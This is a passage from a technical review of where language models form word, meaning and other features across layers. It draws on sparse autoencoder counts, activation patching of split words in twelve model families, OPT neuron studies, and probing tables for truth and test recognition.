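The difference in layer numbering removes even that margin. The GPT-2 Small dictionaries are trained on the residual stream before each layer, so the step there is the change made by the first layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the step is the change made by the second layer. Layer 1 of 12 and layer 2 of 26 are at almost the same relative depth (0.083 and 0.077), so the result now favours the fractional rule. But this pair of models can't settle the question, because Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries begin after the first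 layer and can't measure the change across it, which could be larger still. Gemma 3 27B would be a better test because it has 62 layers, so the fractional rule would put the same step after about five layers.

An earlier study of the same GPT-2 Small dictionaries found a different pattern, in which more than half of all features appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do in the later layers. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated each feature's activations with those of every feature in the next layer. They counted a feature as passed on if its correlation with at least one feature in the next layer was 0.95 or higher. For example, one feature for words about panic is passed on from layer 0 to layer 5.

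The late layers of GPT-2 Small look stable when researchers compare subspaces but unstable when they compare activations. Both results can be true, because a dictionary can keep the same overall directions while its individual features split, merge or become more specialised. Balcells and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "evidence" in any context, which leads two layers later to a feature for evidence in court. They also checked whether the vanished features were still in the next layer's residual stream but missing from its dictionary, and found no sign of that. However, the 0.95 threshold is strict, and a lower one would count more features as surviving.

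### Removing features at different depths

To test whether the model uses single-token features, Cho and colleagues removed them one at a time. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream, ran the rest of the model and measured how far the score of the feature's own token fell. They compared each feature with randomly chosen features of similar activation strength. Across seven combinations of model and dictionary suite, removing single-token features lowered the token's score significantly more than removing the random features in 178 of 208 layers, including all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

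The drop in the token's score is generally larger at deeper layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the average drop is 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between depth and the size of the drop is 0.81, but the increase is uneven. The drop is 0.18 at layer 0 and 0.23 at layer 1, stays below 0.05 from layer 2 to layer 16, first passes 0.1 again at layer 18, and is largest at layer 39, where it reaches 0.62.

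This late increase could serve as the transition point, where a word feature starts to affect the output directly. For Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues list separate averages for only five layers, with drops of 0.012 at layer 12 and 0.140 at layer 18, so the drop must cross 0.1 between those two layers. The absolute rule then predicts that the 9B model crosses 0.1 at layers 13 to 18, and the fractional rule predicts about layers 20 to 29. The 9B model actually crosses at layer 18, which just fits the absolute rule and misses the fractional range by two layers. A somewhat higher threshold would reverse this result, since the 9B curve reaches 0.2 only at layer 20.

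Removing early features changes the logit-lens readings of later layers more than removing late features does. In Gemma 2 2B, the total change is 29,000 units for features in the first quarter of the layers and 4,000 for those in the last quarter. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features matter mainly through the layers that follow, and late features through the output. The direction of the effect is plausible, but their wording suggests that the total is a sum over all later layers. If so, much of the difference comes from position alone, because a feature in the first quarter has seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter, and 29,000 is about seven times 4,000.

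### The same model under different dictionaries

Cho and colleagues find that single-token features are 46 times as common in Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope as in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. They don't treat this as a finding about the models, since the tokenizer, training data and dictionary recipe all differ. The detector also explains much of the gap. Llama Scope's conversion from TopK to JumpReLU changes how activations are distributed, and the activation-based test then finds almost no single-token features in Llama 3.1 8B. The embedding-based detector finds 2,872 there, 0.27% of all features, and all of them fire on the expected token. Its counts for Gemma 2 9B add up to 0.55%, about twice the Llama share.

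In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a feature lowers its token's score most at layer 1, by 1.83, and by only 0.11 at layer 30. This is close to the reverse of the Gemma pattern. Two models are not enough to determine whether the cause is Llama or Llama Scope.

Comparing dictionaries trained on the same base model avoids this problem and shows that the choice of dictionary can change the profile. For Gemma 3 1B, Cho and colleagues applied the embedding-based detector to Gemma Scope dictionaries and to a community suite that uses BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. With Gemma Scope, the number of single-token features is lowest in layers 1 to 3 and stays between 109 and 150 in every later layer. With BatchTopK, it starts at 236, falls to 25 at layer 5 and climbs to 166 at layer 23. The Gemma Scope counts suggest that these features are spread evenly through the model,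 while the BatchTopK counts suggest that they are concentrated at the two ends. The BatchTopK dictionaries are twice as wide, which allows higher counts but wouldn't by itself produce a dip in the middle.

The choice of suite also changes the measured effect of removing a feature. Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B where both suites had a feature for the same token in the same layer. Removing the BatchTopK feature pushed the token down the model's ranking by 278 places on average, against 196 for the Gemma Scope feature. The difference was larger in layers 0 to 18, at 324 against 112, and the two suites converged in later layers. A dictionary that mainly changes the results for early layers will change how damage appears to vary with depth. Agreement between the suites also depended on the type of token. They agreed on how many later layers a feature affects for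 93% of code and maths tokens, but for only 29% of function words such as "the".

The activation function isn't the full explanation. In layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues compared 142 matched features from TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of equal width. The JumpReLU features did more damage (in 311 places, against 200 for TopK), although the JumpReLU suite had done less in the larger comparison. Sparsity had a strong effect in the TopK dictionaries, where reducing the number of active entries from 100 to 25 raised the average drop in the token's score from 0.036 to 0.152. In the JumpReLU dictionaries, the drop stayed near 0.04 from 14 to 95 active entries. They also compared eight dictionary types at layer 12, and six had nearly equal shares of single-token features, from 0.92% to 0.99%. But the detector allows at most 1%, which largely explains the agreement.

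Some of these distortions follow from the dictionary objective. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) proves that in an idealised dictionary that fully optimises the classic objective, no feature can be active only when some other feature is active. A broad feature and a narrower one contained within it therefore can't both appear unchanged in the dictionary. A dictionary with more entries also divides its categories more finely, regardless of how the network uses them. For example, a smaller dictionary may have one feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, while a larger one has separate features for its letters and its digits.

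If a researcher places the transition at the layer where broad features begin to outnumber narrow ones, using a wider dictionary will probably move it, even though the model is the same, because a wider dictionary will have more narrow features. Dorrell's analysis doesn't cover the TopK and JumpReLU functions used in current suites, but the rise in single-token features with dictionary width in GPT-2 Small is in the direction it predicts. Dorrell also found that real dictionaries satisfy the optimality conditions on text like their training text and increasingly fail on text less like it, so comparisons also need to keep the test text fixed.

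Sparsity is easier to control. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* compares layers using the dictionary at each layer whose average number of active entries is closest to a common target. Gemma Scope 2 has fixed sparsity targets from the start. Neither approach equalises dictionary width per dimension between small and large models.

### One dictionary shared by all layers

Lawson and colleagues trained a single dictionary on all layers of a model, which avoids having to match features between separate dictionaries. Each token's vector at each layer is a separate training example, so a feature has the same definition at every layer and researchers can see directly where it is active. They trained such dictionaries on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using 1 billion tokens, 32 active entries per vector and 64 dictionary entries per dimension of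 the vector. The reconstructions miss about 8% to 11% of the variance in the activations, which is comparable to the results from separate dictionaries.

They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. Instead, for any one token, a feature is usually active at a single layer, but that layer differs from token to token. To quantify this, they treat the layer $\ell$ at which feature $j$ is active as a random variable, weighted by the strength of the activation, and compute

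$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_j[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid j)]}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

The ratio is 0 if every feature is active at only one layer, and 1 if each feature is spread across layers as widely as all features together. It lies between 0.54 and 0.88 and generally rises with model size. For a single token, a feature's spread is only about 1% to 10% of its total spread.

A feature that has no fixed layer can't contribute to a sharp transition. One word might reach the "meaning" stage at layer 5 and another at layer 12, so the average over many words would change gradually even if each word changed abruptly. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found such wide intervals for their boundaries.

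The ratio's rise with model size also suggests that deeper models are not only stretched copies of shallower ones, as they would be under a strict fractional rule. In a stretched copy, each feature would cover the same share of the layers, so the ratio would stay the same. However, the dictionary grows with the model's width and not with its number of layers, so each entry may have to cover more layers in a deeper model.

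Lawson and colleagues plot one result against relative layer, the cosine similarity between the residual stream at neighbouring layers. Across six Pythia models of up to 2.8B parameters, similarity is higher in larger models. This is consistent with feature types changing at the same relative depth, but also with larger models having all their extra layers in the middle. The plot puts all the models on the same axis by construction, so it doesn't test whether relative depth is the right way to compare them.

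Lawson and colleagues also tested each layer's separate dictionary on the activations of the other layers and recorded the share of variance it failed to explain. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, this error changes sharply between the dictionaries for layers 4 and 5, at a relative depth of 0.21. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, the same break would come after two or three layers if it occurred at the same relative depth, and after five if it occurred at the same absolute depth. They mention no comparable break in that model.

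They publish the full set of errors for Pythia-70M, where the first two layers are the most alike of any neighbouring pair. The layer 0 dictionary leaves 38% of the variance at layer 1 unexplained, and the layer 1 dictionary leaves 30% unexplained at layer 0. For the other neighbouring pairs, the errors range from 34% to 47%. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, the change from the first layer to the second is abrupt, although the measure is different. In Llama 3.2 3B, an unusually large part of the shared dictionary is active only at the first layer. How distinct the first layer is may depend more on the model family than on depth.

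### Features that are active much of the time

Most dictionary features fire rarely, but some fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied these dense features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 entries. To test whether the dense features were an accident of training, the researchers removed their directions from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had hardly any dense features.

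They sorted the features with a separate numerical test for each type. Position features, for instance, must have a rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the start of the text or from the last full stop or line break. The types appear in a recognisable order:

- Before layer 10, many dense features track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and in the earliest layers others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from grammatical words.
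- In the middle layers, some stay active over long stretches of text on one topic. Steering the model along them at layers 12 to 17 moved its continuations towards that topic.
- In the last layers, some regulate how certain the prediction is, and others promote next tokens that start with a particular letter. At layer 25, letter features make up 20% of the dense ones.

These results fit the early-middle-late account and add explicit tests and layer numbers. Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces spanned by the densest features at each pair of layers. They found one cluster at layers 0 to 4 and another at layers 10 to 22, with a gradual shift between them and a clear change in the last few layers. The first cluster covers the first 19% of the model's layers, and the second runs from 38% to 88% of its depth. The second range is close to the 38% to 92% that Anthropic gave for the workspace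 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the measures have little in common and two models aren't enough to show a pattern.

Sun and colleagues gave layer-by-layer results for one model at one dictionary width, and their categories cover less than half of its dense features. Only about 100 of the 16,384 features at layer 25 are dense. Dorrell also cautions that dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, and that the dictionary objective alone can produce such pairs. This is consistent with the removal experiment, because the dense directions can be real even if the dictionary determines how many features represent them.

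Gemma 2 9B would be the natural next model to test. Its middle cluster should begin at about layer 16 if feature types change at the same relative depth in models of different sizes, or at layer 10 if they change at the same absolute layer. The sparse autoencoders needed for this test have been public since 2024.

### Pythia-12B and the limits of a small dictionary

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) examined both depth and size in the Pythia family. They studied depth in the largest model, Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers. Grouping the layers by the similarity of their activations splits them into three blocks: layers 1 to 3, layers 4 to 35 and layer 36, counting from 1. These blocks contain 8%, 89% and 3% of the layers, far from equal thirds. The grouping is based on activations rather than dictionary features, so the types of feature may still change within the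 middle block.

In the dictionaries, which were trained on a handful of layers, features from layers 10 and 15 are active mainly near the layer they came from, while those from layer 30 are active across much of the upper part of the model. Features from the first layers become less active in the middle of the model, and their activity partly returns at the output. If early and late layers both represent individual tokens, a count of token features won't fall steadily with depth, and a method that looks for a single crossing could pick the wrong one.

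Sawmya and colleagues compared ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, by counting how many of the 12B model's subject features, such as those for physics or law, were active in each. The share rises from under 5% in the 160M model to about 95% in the 410M model. However, the design can't locate a transition, so this jump isn't good evidence of how features depend on scale.

The most basic limitation is that the study doesn't compare layers. Each model contributes one set of activations, so the result shows whether a feature is active in a model but not where. The dictionary is also very small, with 512 entries for a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, and only 211 of those entries were ever active in training. Sawmya and colleagues chose this size because they wanted broad subject categories. Only one entry can be active at a time, so a vector that carries a word, its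 context and a forming prediction gets a single label for whichever is strongest. The dictionary therefore can't show one type fading as another grows. And because the input is the last token of an exam question, the words themselves vary little.

The jump at 410M may reflect a better match between the models' activations rather than a change in their features. To apply the 12B dictionary to smaller models, Sawmya and colleagues rotated each model's activations to match those of the 12B model as closely as possible. The match is poor for the smallest models. The correlation between the two sets of pairwise similarities is only 0.34 at 14M and rises sharply from 410M onwards, which is also where the subject features seem to appear.

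## The early transition: from tokens to words

Counts of dictionary features show where single-word features are common, but not where a model finishes joining word pieces. Researchers can locate this step more directly because they know what the result should look like for many words. For example, a tokenizer may store "table" as one token, but a researcher can feed the model "ta" followed by "ble" instead. If the model joins the pieces correctly, its later layers should process them like the single token.

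Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used this idea to measure detokenization in twelve models. These include three sizes of Pythia and two each of GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, so the results can test the fractional, absolute and output-distance rules on one well-defined task.

### How a model joins a split word

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last piece of a word is the first position that can combine information from the whole word. Busigin and Pinter therefore ran each word through Llama 2 7B twice, once as a single token and once split into pieces, and compared the vector of the single token with that of the last piece. They defined canonicity as the cosine similarity of the two vectors after the second-to-last layer.

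When canonicity is high, the model ends up with nearly the same vector for the split word as for the whole word, and its predictions tend to agree too. In the top fifth of splits by canonicity, the most likely next token is the same as for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth. The position of the split makes a large difference. The model treats "ad" plus "vanced" much like "advanced", but after "advance" plus "d" it predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

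To find out which layers do the joining, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones. For example, "po" plus "or" succeeds, with a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" plus "or" fails, with 0.48. They ran the failed split again, but at one layer they replaced part of the activation at "or" with the corresponding activation from the successful run. This technique is called activation patching. If the late vector now resembles "poor" instead of "error", the replaced activation carried information needed to build "poor". The result is the share of the gap that the replacement closes:

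$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{failed}}}{s_{\text{successful}} - s_{\text{failed}}}$$

Each $s$ measures similarity to the whole word "poor". Across all pairs, $s_{\text{failed}}$ averages about 0.43 and $s_{\text{successful}}$ about 0.95, so closing 80% of the gap means reaching a similarity of about 0.85.

Busigin and Pinter number layers from 0, so their layer 1 is the second layer. In pairs like "poor" and "error", which share the last piece, replacing the attention output of layer 1 closes 53% of the gap, more than replacing the output of any other single component. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food" (both split after "fo"), the same replacement closes only 1%, while replacing the MLP output of layer 1 closes 53%. Attention thus passes a signal about the first piece to the last one, and the MLP combines that signal with the last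 piece.

The signal is largely specific to word pieces. When Busigin and Pinter made the same attention replacement in pairs of ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on a comparable measure. As they turned the MLP's output up from zero to normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They see this as evidence against a simple lookup, in which the MLP would recognise the pieces and retrieve a stored word all at once.

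Longer words take more layers, but not in proportion to their length. In Llama 2 7B, words split into two pieces reach the 80% mark at layer 2, and words split into six pieces reach it at layer 6. Each piece in between passes information along about one layer later than the piece before it. When two three-piece words differ only in the middle piece, which is closer to the end, they reach the mark at layer 3 instead of layer 5. The number of layers therefore depends on the word and how far information has to travel. The absolute rule seemed plausible for this kind of task.

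### The rules tested on three families

To compare models, Busigin and Pinter replaced the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed at least 80% of the gap. From that layer on, the last piece's vector holds most of what later layers need to build the word, and the model depends little on the earlier pieces. The table lists the layer numbers as they reported them. Relative depth is calculated for two-piece words as $(\ell + 1)/L$, where $\ell$ is the layer number, because it counts completed layers.

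| Model | Positional encoding | $L$ | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.13 |
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.12 |
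| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 0.20 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 | 0.17 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 0.33 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 0.34 |

For each of the three word lengths, the transition occurs at the same layer number in all three Pythia models, which fits the absolute rule exactly. Its relative depth therefore halves from the 16-layer model to the 32-layer one. The layer number is the same in the 410M and 1B models, although the 1B model has more parameters and fewer layers. It is also the same in the 6.9B model, which is four times as wide as the 410M model.

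For each pair of models, the next table shows the layer each rule predicts for the deeper model, based on the shallower one, alongside the layer that Busigin and Pinter found. Predictions are rounded to the nearest layer.

| From → to | Pieces | Found | Fractional | Absolute | Output-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B → 6.9B | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 19 |
| | 3 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 21 |
| | 4 | 6 | 13 | 6 | 22 |
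| GPT-2 Large → XL | 2 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 19 |
| | 3 | 14 | 18 | 13 | 25 |
| | 4 | 17 | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| OPT-1.3B → 6.7B | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 15 |
| | 3 | 13 | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| | 4 | 14 | 15 | 11 | 19 |

For Pythia, the fractional rule is wrong by four to seven layers, far more than the one-layer resolution of the measurement. GPT-2 also fits the absolute rule for two-piece words. For longer words, the transition comes slightly later in the deeper model but stays closer to the absolute prediction than to the fractional one. In OPT, the transition instead moves three layers deeper at every word length, and the fractional rule is off by at most about one layer. The output-distance rule fails in all three families.

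The evidence from OPT is weaker than that from Pythia. It comes from two models whose widths also differ by a factor of two, so the shift may be due to width rather than depth. If each transition has an error of one layer, the true shift could be as small as one layer. The gap also closes gradually over many layers in OPT, so a somewhat different threshold could move the crossing more than it would in Pythia, where the curve is steep.

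Measuring how much of the gap a model has closed by a fixed layer avoids having to choose a threshold. If the transition happened at the same relative depth in every model, deeper models would have closed less of the gap by layer 1. The Pythia models don't follow this pattern. The 16-layer model has closed 60%, the 24-layer model 74% and the 32-layer model 62%. The two GPT-2 models have each closed 2.3%. In OPT the figure does fall with depth, from 26% in the 24-layer model to 16% in the 32-layer model.

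### Positional encoding as a cause

Three of the models have 32 layers, but the transition for two-piece words comes at layer 2 in Llama 2 7B, layer 3 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 10 in OPT-6.7B. Layer count therefore can't explain the differences between families. Positional encoding, the way a model represents the order of its tokens, does separate the models.

GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT use learned absolute positions. They learn one vector for each position and add it to the token's own vector at the input. Pythia, GPT-J, Llama and Gemma use rotary positional encoding (RoPE). Attention compares the current token's query vector with an earlier token's key vector. In each attention layer, RoPE rotates both vectors by angles proportional to their tokens' positions, so the match between them depends on how far apart the tokens are. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers the attention score in proportion to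 that distance.

Busigin and Pinter summarise the split as layers 1 to 5 for rotary models and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions, with ALiBi between them. For two-piece words alone, the range for rotary models narrows to layers 1 to 3. The two groups overlap in width, depth, parameter count, training data, tokenizer and the MLP's activation function. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share their training data, tokenizer and type of activation function, yet the transition comes at layer 1 in GPT-J and layer 5 in GPT-Neo. But they also differ in size, and the twelve models belong to only eight families, so there are fewer than twelve independent cases.

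Busigin and Pinter suggest that a model with rotary position embeddings can focus attention sharply on the previous token in a single early layer. A model with learned position embeddings would first have to compute from their absolute positions that two tokens are adjacent, which would spread the work over several layers. They say they have not tested this explanation.

Research on RoPE supports the first half of it. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, showed how an attention head can pick out the previous token by position alone. Suppose that every token has the same key $k$, and that the query is $k$ turned back by one step. For a rotation of $g$ radians per token, the score between the current token at position $i$ and an earlier one at position $j$ is

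$$\lVert k \rVert^2 \cos\big(g\,(j - i + 1)\big)$$

This is largest at $j = i - 1$, the previous token, and a longer $k$ makes the peak sharper. Barbero and colleagues proved that such heads can be arbitrarily sharp, and they found one in the first layer of Gemma 7B. They also proved that a model with no positional encoding can't have such heads, but that proof doesn't cover learned positions.

*CRoPE* (2026) gives a toy argument for the second half. In its example task, the current token determines whether attention should look one step away or two. A model with RoPE can solve this in one attention layer. The paper argues that one layer isn't enough with absolute positions, because the input embedding fixes the balance between token and position information. Joining word pieces is simpler, though, since the relevant piece is usually next to the current one.

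GPT-2 Small seems to manage that simpler task in its first layer, despite its learned positions. Kamoda and colleagues showed this from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. They rewrote the first layer's attention score as a sum of six terms, which separates the effect of the tokens from the effect of their positions:

- The token-to-token term favours pieces that form words together. When the current token is "iens", one head gives its two highest scores, out of 50,257 tokens, to "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens".
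- Two terms that depend only on position combine to favour nearby tokens. One grows steadily towards the current position, and the other rises and falls in waves.

The terms are added, so a token that is both nearby and a likely partner gets the highest score. Kamoda and colleagues also tested the same head on real text and found the preference for nearby tokens there.

So a first layer can find the right piece even with learned positions. But the attention weights don't show whether the layer retrieves enough information from that piece to build the word. GPT-2 Small could attend to the right piece in its first layer and still need several more layers to build the word. This is a guess, because GPT-2 Small isn't one of the twelve models.

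BLOOM poses a different problem for the explanation. It uses ALiBi, which gives attention direct access to distance, and by layer 1 it has closed 51% of the gap for two-piece words, almost the same as Gemma 2 2B. But for four-piece words it takes until layer 17 of 30, a greater relative depth than in any of the models with learned positions. Busigin and Pinter attribute this to ALiBi encoding position less sharply. If they are right, it matters how precisely attention can use relative position, as well as whether it has access to it.

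Positional encoding also doesn't explain which rule a family follows. GPT-2 and OPT both use learned positions, but as models get deeper, the transition stays at nearly the same layer in GPT-2 and moves by three layers in OPT. A direct test would need two model families that differ only in positional encoding, each with models of several depths.

### Other measures and naturally split words

The choice of measure affects where the early transition appears as much as it does for later ones. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues also studied artificially split words in Llama 2 7B in *From Tokens to Words* (2024). They used a version of the logit lens that compares the last piece's vector with the input embeddings of whole words. The original word becomes the closest match with high accuracy only from layer 8, and accuracy peaks at over 80% around layer 15. Patching puts the transition at layer 2 of the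 same model.

The two results are compatible because the measures detect different events. Patching finds the layer at which the last piece has received enough information for the rest of the network to complete the word. The lens finds the layers at which the vector resembles the word's embedding, which may happen much later or never. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the last piece attends strongly to the pieces before it in the first two or three layers and attends little to them afterwards, which agrees with the earlier layer found by patching.

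Words that the tokenizer always splits are harder to study because they have no single-token version for comparison. Busigin and Pinter had to leave them out, although these words include the rare words and technical terms for which detokenization matters most. When they placed their artificially split words in ordinary sentences, a simple probe at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B still predicted which splits would succeed, so the result isn't limited to words shown in isolation.

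Kaplan and colleagues took words that the tokenizer naturally splits into pieces and inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. Llama 2 7B's accuracy peaked at 64% with vectors from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked, so this test can't identify a transition layer for them.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, applied a similar test to parts of words and found that models often build words from left to right. For example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". "Lay" is readable at the second piece in the first layer, and "Layla" is readable at the last piece in the fifth layer. Busigin and Pinter found a similar gradual passing of information in artificial splits.

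Rotary models can recover words at different depths. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed three models text split all the way into single characters and measured how many of the usual tokens they could read from each layer. Gemma 2 9B recovers most of them in its early layers. Llama 3.2 3B recovers about a quarter early and most of the rest only in the middle-to-late layers. Both use RoPE, so positional encoding can't account for the difference.

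Word recovery still appears to matter most in the early layers. When Yang and colleagues removed the recovered words from Llama's vectors starting in the early layers, its answers became much worse, but removing them only from later layers had little effect. Blocking attention between the characters of a word in the first five layers also reduced recovery in all three models.

### Token detectors in the first half of OPT

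An earlier study of OPT models found a pattern closer to the fractional rule. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined MLP neurons in models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, or 12 to 64 layers. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, which outputs exactly zero when a neuron is off, so the researchers didn't need to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active.

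Many neurons in the first half of each network never activated, even over 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of neurons were inactive. The second half of each network had almost no inactive neurons. If the boundary is at half depth in every model, it falls after layer 6 in the smallest and after layer 32 in the largest, which fits neither the absolute nor the output-distance rule.

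Voita and colleagues then searched the lower half for token detectors, neurons that respond to one token or a small group of related ones. To qualify, a neuron had to meet two conditions:

- It switches on at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears.
- No more than five such tokens account for at least 95% of its activity.

The 66B model has 5,351 detectors. One responds to "weather" in its various spellings, and another to "school" and "schools". In more than 80% of cases, the detector's output points away from the token that triggered it, which helps to clear the current word from the residual stream and make room for the next one.

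The detectors' location within the lower half changes with model size. In the smaller models, their number rises over the first layers and then falls, while from 13B upwards, many are present from the first layer. If the phase depended only on relative depth, the profile would have the same shape at every size, so relative depth describes the end of this phase better than its beginning. The search for detectors covered only the lower half, so they aren't separate evidence that the phase ends there; that evidence comes mainly from the unused neurons.

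The 350M model is an exception. It has no unused neurons, and its neurons don't specialise in a few tokens. Voita and colleagues point out that it applies normalisation after the attention and MLP blocks instead of before them. It has the same number of layers as the 1.3B model, so depth can't be the reason.

### Why neuron counts and patching can disagree

Counts of a neuron type can track relative depth even when models of different sizes join tokens into words at the same layer number. Patching finds the layer by which this joining is nearly complete for a typical word, and adding layers after it doesn't delay the joining. Neuron counts measure how a type of neuron is distributed across all of a model's layers, and those neurons can spread over more layers in a deeper model.

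Token detectors can spread out in this way because they don't depend on one another. A detector for "weather" at layer 20, for example, doesn't depend on a detector for "school" at layer 10. Voita and colleagues found that each layer of the 66B model has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but all layers together cover more than 10,000, since each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below don't. A deeper model could therefore have token detectors in many more layers and still join "po" and "or" by layer 3.

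The number of unused neurons also depends on a model's capacity. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent a limited number of simple patterns, so a large model has more neurons there than it needs, while later layers represent a much larger range of meanings and use all their neurons. On this account, the boundary is where layers stop having more neurons than they need, and its position doesn't directly depend on how many steps it takes to join two pieces.

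This explanation is plausible but not established, because the neuron counts come only from OPT. Patching results from OPT also support the fractional rule, with the transition about a third of the way through both models. The two methods support different rules only when the OPT counts are compared with patching results from Pythia or GPT-2. Counts can also follow the absolute rule. In Gemma 2, a rotary family, the number of single-token dictionary features dropped at nearly the same layer number in the 2B and 9B models. The model family may therefore matter more than the type of measure.

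Counting token detectors in Pythia could separate these explanations, since its patching results are so clear. If the detectors thin out at the same layer number in the 410M, 1B and 6.9B models, the difference between OPT and Pythia comes from the models. If they thin out at the same relative depth, it comes from the measure. The count would need a new definition of an active neuron, because Pythia's activation function, GELU, rarely outputs exactly zero.

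## Probing results for meaning and other abstract properties

Researchers don't know in advance what the representation of a property like truth should look like, as they do for a split word, so they usually train a probe on every layer and record where it works best. Across model sizes, the results for several properties follow no single rule. The clearest disagreement is within the Qwen2.5 family, where the best layer for judging truth stays between 64% and 80% of the way through the model at all seven sizes, while the best layer for telling a test from ordinary use moves from almost the last layer to the first.

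The truth results come from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), and the test-recognition results come from *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) probed for semantic roles (who did what to whom). Henry measured 17 concepts, such as certainty and sarcasm, in all eight Pythia sizes. The table gives the best layer for each model, with its relative depth in brackets.

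| Model | $L$ | Truth | Test recognition | Semantic roles | 17 concepts (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 16 (0.67) | 8 (0.33) | | |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 18 (0.64) | 27 (0.96) | | |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 27 (0.75) | 35 (0.97) | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 19 (0.68) | about 16 (0.56) | | |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 31 (0.65) | 1 (0.02) | | |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 45 (0.70) | 2 (0.03) | | |
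| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 64 (0.80) | | | |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | | 23 (0.89) | | |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | | 41 (0.98) | | |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | | 14 (0.30) | | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | | 6 (0.38) | | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | | 12 (0.43) | | |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | | | 11 (0.92) | |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | | | 17 (0.71) | |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | | | 1 (0.17) | 3.8 (0.63) |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | | | 4 (0.33) | 4.7 (0.39) |
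| Pythia-410M | 24 | | | 10 (0.42) | 10.2 (0.42) |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | | | | 9.4 (0.59) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | | | | 13.4 (0.56) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | | | | 14.9 (0.47) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | | | | 10.6 (0.33) |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | | | | 14.8 (0.41) |

The layer numbers for test recognition, the 17 concepts, and semantic roles in Pythia are calculated from the published relative depths. Henry counts layers from 0, and his column uses one of several possible conventions.

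### Truth in seven sizes of Qwen2.5

Wu and Wei built their statements from Wikidata5M, a large public collection of facts. Each true statement has a false version that differs only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version has "United States Marine Corps" instead. The false answer is always the true answer for someone else, so no word marks a statement as false. The test statements also use different relations from the training statements, so a probe trained on birthplaces and employers might be tested on military service.

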